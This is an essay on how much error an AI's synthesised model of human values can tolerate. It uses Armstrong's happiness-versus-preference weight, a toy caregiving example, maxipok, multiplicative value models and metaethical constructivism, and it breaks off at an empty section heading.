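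Dai's halving was only an illustration. In the square-root model, lowering q from 1 to 0.05 reduces Uₚ by about 95%. The loss falls to about 50% only if returns diminish far more steeply, as when each good grows with the fifth root of its share.

Armstrong denied that q has a true value, but he agreed that his argument was vague and tried to make it more precise. People's preferences seemed to him stronger on the negative side, since losing something they care about feels much worse than gaining it feels good. Maximising one preference tends to push the others to extreme values, so a mixture that gives every preference some weight describes people better than any single preference does. If a formal theory implied that one of the extremes was correct, following it would mean rejecting the preferences people actually have, and he saw no reason to do that.

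This deals with the extremes, but Armstrong conceded that it is less clear about values close to them. He thought the important thing was that every preference gets some positive traction in the future, and he acknowledged that a weight of 1% to 5% might not provide much.

Armstrong's denial that q has a true value doesn't fully answer Dai either, because Dai's conversion works for any weights a person accepts, not only for correct ones. Someone who settles on equal weights and accepts the square-root model loses 26% of the best score if the AI uses q = 0.05. By their own utility function, they should be willing to run almost a 26% risk of extinction to have the AI's q changed to 0.5, and Armstrong doesn't expect people to accept such a risk. He could reply that nobody's weights are definite enough to justify such a figure. This leaves open whether a loss of that size matters once the outcome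 is acceptable.

### How long is a unit of happiness?

John Wentworth raised two other difficulties, one about the scale of the two functions and one about goods with extreme tails, whose best cases score enormously higher than ordinary ones.

The values 5% and 95% are meaningful only once both functions have a scale. Multiplying every happiness score by 10 leaves Uₕ's ranking of outcomes unchanged, so it describes happiness equally well. But a q of 95% now gives preferences an effective weight of 66%, and a q of 5% gives them 0.5%. If the factor is 100, even a q of 95% gives them only 16%. So no one can say that a range of q is safe until someone decides how large a unit of happiness is, and that decision can do as much damage as the choice of q.

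Rescaling each function so that its best outcome scores 10 is a simple remedy, but it fails when one outcome scores far above the rest. The bliss drug from Ana's example scored 100 for happiness. Dividing all happiness scores by 10 brings the drug down to 10, but the nursing home then scores 0.9, the weekend nurse 0.7 and Ana's own plan 0.4, so the ordinary options all score low and almost the same. The AI chooses the drug whenever q is below about 0.52 and Ana's plan whenever it is higher. It never chooses the compromise of hiring the nurse, and about half of Armstrong's range leads to the drug.

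Armstrong's agenda suggests two ways to find a common scale: a general mathematical rule, such as the one above, or the exchange rates in people's own mental models, where they trade one good against another. The second seems better suited to Ana, who has presumably weighed a free evening against her duty to her father many times. It doesn't work for a drug that nobody has tried. A reader of the *Full toy model for preference learning* doubted that people's answers are reliable even about familiar things, because people struggle to keep a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and they don't notice.

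A more basic objection is that there may be no exchange rate to find. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), utility functions neglect the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. If Ana's happiness and her independence are like that, choosing any q means inventing an exchange rate between them. Armstrong would probably accept this, since he thinks that values have to be constructed anyway. Still, the objection suggests that a synthesis should be judged by whether its outcome is tolerable on each scale separately, because a good total could hide a very bad result on one of them.

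### The worst point within reach

If any continuous function that rises with every valued attribute counts as a synthesis, then by Cross and colleagues' theorem about wrong proportions, the AI can end up at the worst point of the Pareto frontier. Armstrong's claim would then require even that point to be acceptable.

In the square-root model, the frontier is a quarter circle that runs from all happiness and no preferences to the reverse. The synthesis Uₕ + Uₚ³/3 formally respects both goods, since it rises whenever either one does. Yet its highest point on the quarter circle is the end where preferences get nothing, because everywhere along the curve, raising Uₚ lowers Uₕ by more than it raises Uₚ³/3.

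Armstrong's weighted sums can't do this in the square-root model, because any q above 0 gives preferences some share, however small. Allowing only weighted sums with q between 5% and 95% limits the AI to an arc of the frontier, and the whole arc is acceptable if its worst point is. The arc runs from a point where Uₚ is 0.05 and Uₕ is almost 1 to the reverse, so the question is whether people could live with those ends. With proportional returns, the frontier is a straight line and the weighted sums jump from one end to the other as q changes, so restricting q doesn't keep the AI away from either end.

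Ana's options are more like the straight line, because the AI jumps from one option to the next as q changes. Even with happiness capped at 10, the AI picks the bliss drug at the low end of Armstrong's range, which he would call a disaster. His range is too wide for her unless the AI can find outcomes that make her almost as happy as the drug while leaving her more of a say.

### Taking care of whichever good is doing worst

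In his replies to Dai, Armstrong suggested that a smooth minimum might work better than a weighted sum. An ordinary minimum judges an outcome by its lowest score alone. A *smooth* minimum gives the lowest score most of the influence, but the other scores still count a little. A common version, with the weights from the original formula, is

M = −(1/k) · log( q·e^(−k·Uₚ) + (1 − q)·e^(−k·Uₕ) )

The number k sets how strongly the lower score dominates. When k is close to 0, M is almost the weighted sum, and when k is very large, M is almost the plain minimum. The table compares the weighted sum with M for k = 1, at the two ends of Armstrong's range.

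| Outcome | Choices respected | Happiness | Sum, q = 0.05 | M, q = 0.05 | Sum, q = 0.95 | M, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss drug | 0 | 10 | **9.50** | 2.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Nursing home | 2 | 9 | 8.65 | 4.98 | 2.35 | 2.05 |
| Ana's plan to the letter | 9 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.05 | **8.75** | 6.88 |
| Plan plus weekend nurse | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | **7.00** | 7.00 | **7.00** |

With the smooth minimum, the AI hires the nurse throughout the range, so Armstrong's claim holds for Ana, as it didn't with the weighted sum. Extreme scores also have much less effect. If the drug scores 100 for happiness, the AI picks it at most values of q with the weighted sum, but only when q is below about 0.00014 with the smooth minimum, because no amount of happiness makes up for a 0 on the other scale.

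The agenda already used something similar for identity preferences. Armstrong would like to be both generous and well read, and he would object to an AI that maximised the sum of the two if this meant he never read again. In the toy model, two robots share the sorting. Beforehand, a robot is indifferent to which of them does the work, but once they have started, it gives its own score a lot of weight until it has caught up with the other robot. A smoothed minimum of the two scores captures this.

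The choice of formula matters too. For generosity and reading, Armstrong wrote down an average that weights each score U in proportion to e^(−U). If one score is stuck at 0, raising the other increases the average only until that score reaches about 1.28, after which the average falls. An AI using this formula could prefer a person to be less generous than they might easily be, so it could end up off the Pareto frontier. M doesn't have this fault, because it rises whenever either score rises.

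The smooth minimum also requires someone to decide what counts as zero happiness, as well as how large a point of happiness is. Adding 4 points to every happiness score doesn't change which outcome a weighted sum favors, since every outcome gains the same amount. With the smooth minimum at q = 0.5, the same change makes the AI switch from the nurse to Ana's own plan, because her happiness no longer appears to be in short supply.

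A hopeless wish causes more serious trouble for the smooth minimum. Suppose Ana also wants her father to recover fully, and nothing can do much about it. Keeping the nurse scores 7 for choices, 7 for happiness and 0 for recovery. An exhausting treatment abroad scores 2, 2 and 0.5. With equal weights, the sum favours the nurse, at 4.67 to 1.5. The smooth minimum favours the treatment, at 1.23 to 1.10, because it puts nearly all its weight on the least satisfied wish. Armstrong's default rules would avoid this, since they add up preferences about the world, including the one for her father's recovery. But they would also add up most of the other things Ana cares about, including some that a weighted sum could sacrifice completely.

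## How much is lost if the outcome is only acceptable?

Armstrong and Dai measured success differently. Armstrong compared the outcome with a *floor* by asking whether people could live with it. Dai converted a loss of value into a risk of extinction, which makes sense only if an outcome is judged by its *share of the best*, the fraction it achieves of the value people could have had. A good-enough standard can use either measure, and an outcome can pass one and fail the other.

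The weekend nurse scores 7 for Ana's choices and 7 for her happiness, so she clears a floor of 5 on each scale. Suppose the household AI can later offer Ana a life that scores 70 on each. The nurse still clears the floor, and Ana's week is as pleasant as before, but it is now worth only 10% of the best available. New options don't move the floor, but they can lower the share of the best that a given outcome achieves, and they can never raise it.

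Measuring how much value is lost requires a zero and a unit. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) assign 0 to extinction and 1 to a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future *mostly great* if it scores above 0.5, and near-best, or a *eutopia*, if it scores above 0.9. The value of a future F, v(F), is the probability p at which getting F for certain is as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. So "half as good" describes what risk would be worth taking to get something better, not how the future would feel to live in.

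The method works only for theories of value that can rank any two prospects. *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected edition of the essay and its companions, acknowledges in a footnote that this is a very substantive assumption. The values of someone like Ana, who has no settled view about many situations, may not satisfy it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. This future would meet almost any standard for an acceptable outcome. Intuitively, it also achieves a large share of the value of the best possible future, since few people would swap it for a 10% chance of something better and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill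 admit that this intuition counts against their view, but they conclude that it is probably mistaken.

### A rule for reaching the floor

The best-known rule that sets a minimum standard is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *maxipok*. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). An AI's values would then only have to be good enough to avoid catastrophe, and nobody would need to settle exactly how much weight to give happiness.

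Bostrom wrote that thinking in terms of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He didn't claim that everything above the floor is equally good. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the assumption of a fairly sharp split *Dichotomy*. If it holds, the two measures agree, because any future that clears the floor also achieves nearly all the value of the best one.

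Their counterexample is a strong world government that would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Let Pₓ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action x, and Kₓ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. With b for the status quo, the gain from x is

(Pₓ − P_b)·K_b + Pₓ·(Kₓ − K_b)

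The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. For the world government, the sum is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Maxipok includes only the first term, so it favors a government that makes things worse overall.

MacAskill and Assadi reject several defences of Dichotomy. One is that every decent civilisation eventually drifts towards the best one. They reply that an immortal dictator might never care what is best. Another is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future without it is worth almost nothing. The evidence for this is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the felt strength of light and sound rises only with the logarithm of the physical strength, and most people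 would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. The three days would be better if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as the best familiar one.

MacAskill and Assadi take no position on how good the best uses of resources are. Even if those uses are extremely good, groups with different values may divide up the galaxies. A future in which a third of all resources go to the best use is worth about a third of the maximum, which is not one of the two outcomes Dichotomy allows.

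The replies to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, include some good objections. One reader pointed out that Bostrom had offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which should be tested by comparing the results of following it with the results of following another rule. Showing that better actions sometimes exist doesn't do that. Another thought that rival governments could agree not to end the world far more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. A third argued that if a great many groups divided up space, good and bad territories would average out, so most futures would have similar value and survival would again matter most. This last argument holds only if nobody can shift the average, for instance by influencing which groups get territory.

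The first reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most events that permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. This may rescue maxipok, though "OK" would no longer mean merely acceptable. It doesn't help anyone who hopes for a wide margin for error in an AI's values, because it implies that most lasting departures from the best are ruinous, which is close to the fragility thesis.

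### Flaws that nobody complains about

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that material abundance and personal freedom would be enough for a mostly great future. They write that since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't find these obviously wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

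Advanced technology would create new ways to go wrong, because theories of wellbeing that give similar advice now would diverge once people could design new kinds of minds. The hedonist view, the preference view and the *objective list* view, which also counts goods such as knowledge and friendship, largely agree today because money and health help on all three. But a universe of machines in constant bliss might be nearly perfect on the hedonist view and nearly worthless on the objective list view. Conversely, a universe of friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if only good experiences count.

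Population size raises a similar problem. A total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it may favour vast numbers of modestly happy lives. A critical-level view counts a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, so it may treat the same lives as a loss. Digital minds raise the problem too. If they have no rights, most of the minds in existence might have much worse lives than they could. But they might soon outnumber and outvote humans if they have full voting rights, which would be a disaster on the view that human values matter in their own right.

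In each case, the people living in the flawed future might be perfectly content, so a floor based on their satisfaction would not detect the flaw. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would accept. But their examples mainly show that people who hold one theory would condemn the ideals of another, and the demands of any one theory may not be hard to meet. The target is narrow only if a single flaw also destroys most of the value that everything else provides.

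### When the parts multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. One score near 0 would then bring the total near 0, whereas in a sum, high scores on other factors could make up for it. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

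Armstrong's case for a wide range of q looks very different if we multiply the two scores. The table uses the square-root model again to compare the results when someone adds the scores with equal weights, multiplies them, or takes the square root of their product.

| The AI's q | Share of best, sum | Share of best, product | Share of best, square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
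| 0.2 | 86% | 47% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 10% | 32% |
| 0 | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The AI behaves the same way in all three columns. With q = 0.2, the outcome falls slightly short for someone who adds the two goods but loses more than half its value for someone who multiplies them. Multiplying, like counting only the worse of the two goods, makes q = 0.05 nearly as bad as q = 0. Much of the dispute over how accurate a synthesis must be is therefore about how values combine.

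The last two columns rank every outcome in the same order, since a larger product always has a larger square root, and differ only in the attitude to risk they represent. The person in the product column would accept a 10% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise nothing, instead of what the AI with q = 0.05 provides. The person in the last column would want a 32% chance. So the share of the best possible value that an outcome achieves depends on a person's attitude to gambles as well as on which outcomes they prefer, and few people have settled attitudes to gambles with the whole future.

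As resources grow, an outcome can become acceptable while still achieving only a small share of the possible value. After resources grow 181-fold, the AI with q = 0.05 matches the original even split on preferences and far exceeds it on happiness, so anyone who would have accepted that split should accept this outcome. But the best possible score is now 9.5 on each scale, so the product of the AI's two scores is still only 10% of the maximum.

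The share of a future's value lost to small errors depends on the number of factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that each factor is independent and equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand exceeds 0.48. If 0.48 is the best feasible value, about 1.6% of futures are mostly great. However, nobody has shown that an AI trained on human preferences would get each factor wrong at random. If it reached 0.9 on each, it would keep 59% of the ideal value with five factors and 35% with ten. With 70 factors, even 0.99 on each would leave slightly less than half.

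Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, objected to the practical lesson in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay. He argued that if value is the product of very many factors, people will still get many of them wrong after any improvement, and going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best outcome's value gains almost nothing. He thought far more was at stake in worlds where better knowledge and bargaining would lead people to get most things right if no catastrophe intervened. MacAskill replied that Shulman's argument holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for five, and that someone might improve all the factors together.

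Moorhouse added that it helps to make the factors rise and fall together, even if none of them improves on average. In the five-factor model, complete correlation raises the average value from about 0.03 to 0.17. This suggests that improving an AI's general ability to work out what people care about may help more than spending the same effort on each value separately, provided the AI uses the ability for that purpose.

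A product of numbers between 0 and 1 also can't be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls this a major mistake, because humanity might make the future worse than extinction by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreating digital minds. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, since two negative factors would multiply into a positive one. The product is a reasonable model of goods that depend on one another, but suffering needs to be modeled separately.

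### Which theories forgive a modest future?

The size of the loss also depends on how much value additional resources add. On an *unbounded* theory, value can grow without limit. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, so value grows roughly in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach of a civilisation that starts from Earth, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best outcome's value. Filling every reachable galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of each one may be several times better than a merely pleasant use. On an unbounded theory, common-sense utopia therefore falls enormously short of the best outcome.

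On a *bounded* theory, value approaches a ceiling, so a future near the ceiling has little left to gain. This gives little support to a good-enough standard if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost a straight line over such a small range. The theory then behaves like the unbounded one.

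The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, and it has to be low. Even then, a lot depends on how a theory treats suffering and other bad things. Let g and b be the amounts of good and bad, in stars' worth, and let f be a function that levels off at 1. On one theory, the value of the outcome is f(g) − f(b), with the good and the bad counted separately. On another, it is f(g − b), with the bad subtracted from the good first. For illustration, let f(x) = 1 − 5⁻ˣ, so a flawless utopia around one star scores 0.8. The second column of results describes a civilisation that fills all 10²² reachable stars, with one star devoted to suffering.

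| Theory of value | Utopia around one star | 10²² stars, one of them bad |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, proportional to resources | 10⁻²² or less | nearly 1 |
| Ceiling on the whole universe | about 10⁻²² | nearly 1 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, good and bad counted separately | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted first | 0.8 | nearly 1 |

Only the last theory is easy to satisfy in both columns. Under the third, a small future is good enough, but one bad star among 10²² removes four-fifths of the value, so a modest and spotless future is much better than a vast one with a trace of suffering. Under the first two, anything modest is almost worthless. The good-enough thesis therefore fits best with a low ceiling and some tolerance of suffering.

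Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the last theory implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out many more galaxies of flourishing. Adding one utopia around a single star then raises the value from 0 to 0.8, although almost nothing has changed. Any theory that considers only humanity's contribution can also prefer one prospect to another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

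A commenter on their summary, OscarD, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. Adding one more star's worth of happy people would then barely change either factor. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest such theory. But MacAskill thought it would still need to consider only humanity's contribution, and that it would probably favour near-term extinction. OscarD accepted the objections and said he found the total view more plausible anyway.

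Any theory that limits how good a future can be but not how bad risks implying that extinction would be better than survival. If common-sense utopia is already near the ceiling, a universe filled with suffering could be around 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. By MacAskill and Assadi's calculation, human survival would then be bad on average if the chance of such a universe were more than one in 10²². A reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that beings whose lives were worse than death could end them, so vast numbers of such lives are unlikely unless someone creates them as a threat. That may hold for free people, but farmed animals can't end their lives, and digital minds owned by someone else might not be able to either.

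Uncertainty about which theory is right doesn't automatically favour caution. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in three theories. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one, which is unbounded, and 0.8 on the other two, which are bounded. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. But averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory. They think it should count for more on the unbounded theory, and one way of giving it more weight makes a gamble with a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia look better than a 90% chance of common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Assadi are warier of such methods because, if theories with larger possible gains count for more, ever more extreme theories can dominate the calculation, however unlikely they are.

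### Satisficing

Someone could accept that a common-sense utopia has only a tiny share of the value of the best possible future and still see nothing wrong with stopping there. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter warns that a future worth 0.00001 of the best sounds barren but might be our own world with all harm and pain removed.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He was describing how people decide when time and information are limited. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that settling for enough can be rational and morally permissible even when a better option is known and available. His example is a fairy-tale hero who is granted a wish and asks only that his family be comfortable for life, which doesn't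 seem foolish even though he could have had more.

The main objection to a good-enough standard is that it permits people to prevent good things for no reason. The philosopher Ben Bradley raised it against satisficing versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Suppose Ana's nurse has started work, the household is above the floor, and an old friend offers to visit Ana's father every Sunday. The AI turns the friend away. The standard allows this because the household is still above the floor, even though the AI has made two people's lives worse and gained nothing.

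Defenders can reply by permitting less than the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice or real effort from the person acting. The AI would then have to accept the visit. But the hero could have made the larger wish without sacrifice or effort, so this version no longer permits his smaller wish, the case that made satisficing attractive. It also gives an AI system little permission to do less than the best, since the AI presumably sacrifices nothing when it accepts a visitor.

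An AI could be justified in settling for a good-enough outcome because searching harder might harm other people. It might take resources they need, or find an outcome that it wrongly rates as excellent, as the railway AI did at high power. This is a reason to stop early even for someone who regrets any shortfall from the best outcome, and it is closer to Simon's satisficing than to Slote's.

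## Does treating values as constructed leave more room for error or less?

We can measure an outcome as a share of the best possible outcome only if something determines which outcome is best. For someone who believes that Ana has true values, those values determine it, even if nobody ever discovers them. Armstrong can't appeal to true values, because on his view the procedure that gives the AI its goals also produces the standard for judging those goals. Developers might find this a relief, since they no longer have one exact target to miss, but it might also alarm them, since they would have no independent standard for detecting a mistake.

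### What constructivists in ethics claim

John Rawls introduced the word *constructivism* into moral theory in his 1980 lectures on Kant. His concern was political. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Rawls thought that if every side in a moral dispute claims to see a truth independent of anyone's reasoning, each can only accuse the others of failing to see it. He wanted a kind of objectivity that people could reach by reasoning together about what to do.

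Later constructivists developed this into a theory of what makes moral claims true. They accept that people can be right or wrong about what they have reason to do, but deny that facts independent of reasoning agents determine the answer. Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian version, holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them. She calls this view *procedural realism* and contrasts it with *substantive realism*, on which a procedure is correct because it tracks truths that were there already.

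A thermometer fits the first picture, since its reading is accurate only if it matches the temperature of the room. An election is closer to the second. Nobody has won until officials apply the voting rules to the ballots, but the officials can still miscount. Two reasonable voting rules can also pick different winners from the same ballots, and the ballots don't determine which rule to use.

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, finds the emphasis on procedures inadequate and puts the *practical standpoint* at the centre instead. This is roughly the point of view of someone who already values some things. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition of a reason. By that definition, the loneliness of Ana's father is a reason for her to stay in if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint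 of her other judgments about reasons. No further fact makes his loneliness a reason. Guardo calls the view subjectivist because what Ana has reason to do depends on what she actually values.

When a reader asked about the correct weight on happiness, Armstrong similarly answered that people can judge a weight only by the other things they care about.

Some philosophers doubt that constructivism is a separate theory. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) attribute much of this doubt to the lack of a clear account of what words like "ought" and "wrong" mean. Without one, a constructivist who has to answer the traditional questions may turn out to hold some other well-known view. Schwartz and Velasco try to supply the account, starting from Street's work. Developers need such an account too, because anyone who says that a synthesis is wrong has to mean something by "wrong".

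Constructivists disagree about whether the starting point matters. Kantian constructivists think that anyone who values anything must, on reflection, value some particular thing. For Korsgaard this is humanity, meaning the capacity for rational choice. Her example of someone who falls short is a Mafioso, whose role gives him loyalties he can't justify on universal principles. Humean constructivists think no single thing must be valued by everyone who values anything, so people who start in different places may reflect without error and still end up far apart.

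The disagreement between Korsgaard and the Humeans affects the margin for error more than calling values constructed does. If Korsgaard is right, every sound construction of human values contains the same core, and a synthesis without it is mistaken whatever else it gets right. If the Humeans are right, many syntheses could be sound, and some might have little in common.

### Mistakes without a right answer

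A reader of Armstrong's agenda took a near-extreme Humean position, writing that once someone has specified a procedure for learning values and a way of modelling people, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check itself against. The reader found this counterintuitive but liberating, and worried about how it would sound to the public. Another reader suggested a gentler wording, that people have no *consistent* preferences and the AI looks for a good approximation to their contradictory ones. Armstrong replied that this was partly why he speaks of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one.

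Even if values are constructed, people can still be wrong about the facts. Armstrong's agenda describes someone who wants to date a particular person because they expect to be happy and respected as a result. If they are deluded about that, the AI should count happiness and respect as their preferences and steer them away from the relationship. Nobody needs a theory of value to recognise this kind of mistake. Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that the same is true of most textbook cases of Goodhart's law. For example, trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring may not foresee that this teaches the dolphins to tear the litter into smaller pieces.

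Steiner thinks the idea of true values causes trouble in harder cases. He calls the usual picture *Absolute Goodhart*, in which human values are an almost impossibly small target and an AI that optimises anything else will drift away from them. In his alternative, *Relative Goodhart*, people can compare one set of inferred values only with other sets, so the warnings about proxies and true values become warnings about how far reasonable inferences diverge from one another.

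He still counts some AI behavior as bad. An AI behaves badly if it models people, or settles a conflict between two models of them, in a way they would object to. It also behaves badly if it pushes the world to a point where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. The household AI would model Ana in a way she objects to if it treated her guilt as a wish when she regards it as a burden. Putting her on the bliss drug would be bad for the last reason, since after a month of it there might be no answer to what she prefers.

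Steiner acknowledges that his account is circular, because the AI has to model people to learn how they want to be modeled, but he thinks this is acceptable. But more than one model can confirm itself. Suppose one model of Ana is based only on what she says when she is calm, and another only on what she says late at night when she is exhausted. When calm, she says that nobody should listen to her when she is tired. When exhausted, she says that she is just putting on a brave face when she seems calm. An AI that began with either model would find it confirmed and have no reason to switch.

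How much room for error constructed values leave depends on what constructivists take to be fundamental. Suppose a bug makes the AI ignore everything Ana says on Sundays. On a purely procedural account, whatever the procedure outputs is right by definition, so the bug can't produce an error and the margin for error is unlimited but useless. On Street's account, the output is mistaken because it doesn't survive scrutiny from Ana's other judgments, which give no reason to discount what she says on Sundays. Southwood (2018) rejects both accounts and gives the central role to standards of correct reasoning, so the mistake would be inferring that a remark doesn't count because it was made on a Sunday. Street's and Southwood's accounts both give developers something to check a procedure against, but neither gives them a complete set of values.

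Consistency alone is too weak a check. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A synthesis that ranked outcomes higher the more miserable they made Ana could still be consistent.

### Three syntheses of one person

Suppose Ana's father dies, and the AI can build a replica of him that talks, remembers and jokes as he did. Ana has never thought about this. Three syntheses of her values fit everything she has ever said about nurses, neighbours and evenings out. One extends her love of his company to the replica, another extends her dislike of pretence to it, and the third does a little of both. Outcome X is a life with the replica, and outcome Y is a set of recordings and a weekly dinner with her father's old friends. Each synthesis gives each outcome a score from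 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as approval.

| Outcome | Company synthesis | No-pretence synthesis | Mixed synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: the replica | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Y: recordings and dinners | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If only one synthesis has to approve, both outcomes pass. If all three have to approve, only Y passes. X also passes if a majority has to approve, and it barely passes on its average score, which is 0.5.

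Having many possible syntheses can therefore leave more room for error or less, depending on the rule used to derive a standard from them. Suppose, for example, that each synthesis accepts half of all possible outcomes, independently of the others.

| Number of admissible syntheses | Outcomes that at least one approves | Outcomes that all approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
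| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Real syntheses of one person would agree much more than this, because they share the same raw material. Where they agree completely, the two columns are identical, and it makes no difference whether Ana's values are constructed or discovered. The rule matters in situations like the replica, where her past doesn't determine the answer. Those are also the situations a powerful AI is most likely to create.

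The argument that construction widens the margin relies on the one-approval rule. On this argument, if three syntheses are equally faithful to Ana, then acting on any of them is acting faithfully. But an AI that needs only one approval can use whichever synthesis gives the highest score. Between X and Y, it picks X, because X's highest score is 0.9 and Y's is 0.6. With more options, it would look for the highest score that any synthesis gives any outcome, however the other syntheses rated that outcome. Extreme optimisation is at least as dangerous under this rule as it is with a single slightly wrong proxy.

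Requiring every synthesis to approve an outcome removes this danger but may be too strict. With enough syntheses, there may be no outcome that all of them approve, and the AI would then need another instruction. Armstrong's remark that a mixture describes people better than any single preference suggests a compromise, and most compromises would favour Y. But the idea that values are constructed doesn't determine which of these rules to use. Ana might have a view about how cautious to be when accounts of her disagree, but that view would be another preference for the syntheses to interpret.

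Some of the disagreement may be about facts rather than choices. A reader of Armstrong's agenda valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to extend this preference to every possible situation, because there was no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such experiences. If there is a fact about whether the replica feels anything, and Ana cares about it, one synthesis may be wrong about the world. Armstrong agreed that machine learning in 2019 could not settle such questions. This leaves less room for error than the talk of free choices suggests.

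Constructivism does help when the disagreement is only about small differences. Economists usually model people as if their preferences were precise, and some infer that welfare must be precisely measurable too, since rational people ought to have precise preferences. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this inference a fallacy. Even if a person ought to adopt exact preferences, it doesn't follow that an exact measure of her welfare already existed. An AI may have to give her happiness a weight of 0.43 to act at all, but that doesn't mean another AI that chose 0.45 was wrong by 0.02.

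### Is anything lost by staying near home?

Steiner has another reason for thinking that the target is bigger than it looks. The AI only has to land somewhere in what he calls the "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could reasonably impute to people, rather than find a single point. He adds that the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in the strange states of the world where the different accounts of people's values disagree, and that there is no indescribable heaven to be found there.

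If Steiner is right, an AI that stays among situations people understand gives up very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill would say that it might give up nearly everything, because the best use of the galaxies could be unlike anything in a common-sense utopia. Steiner would have to answer that no fact makes that distant future better for people whose preferences don't extend to it. This answer works against someone who measures value by what present preferences imply, but not if their present preferences already favour vast numbers of happy beings, since those preferences do extend that far.

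A reader of Steiner's post thought that staying close to the familiar might be impossible, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technology. Sometimes every option is strange. The reader suggested that people already trust their own future preferences in strange situations because they have no alternative. Steiner didn't trust his own judgment in such situations, at least when they were chosen because his judgment of them would be odd. He preferred an AI that would look at these situations and decide to avoid them.

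Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* gives the example of a learner that sees the numbers from 0 to 20 with their binary equivalents and then has to convert 33. None of the examples needs more than five binary digits, but 33 is 100001, which needs six. A learner that always writes five digits makes no mistake on the examples but fails on every number above 31. Arithmetic shows that those answers are wrong. When the household AI extends Ana's values to a replica of her father, there may be nothing comparable to show whether it has made a mistake. Steiner writes that all the information that decides how a system generalises beyond its examples has to come from the model and the training procedure.

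One reader of Steiner's series argued that Goodhart's law is meant as an impossibility result, showing that an AI with a proxy goes wrong even in the most favourable case, where true values exist. The reader concluded that without true values the problem remains and may get worse. Steiner replied that he was arguing against the habit of checking an AI against a single known utility function, and that the big question is how to define misalignment without one. His list of bad behaviours gives a partial definition. He presents it as a way of thinking about possible failures and doesn't claim to have solved alignment.

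### Would a capable AI find the right answer by itself?

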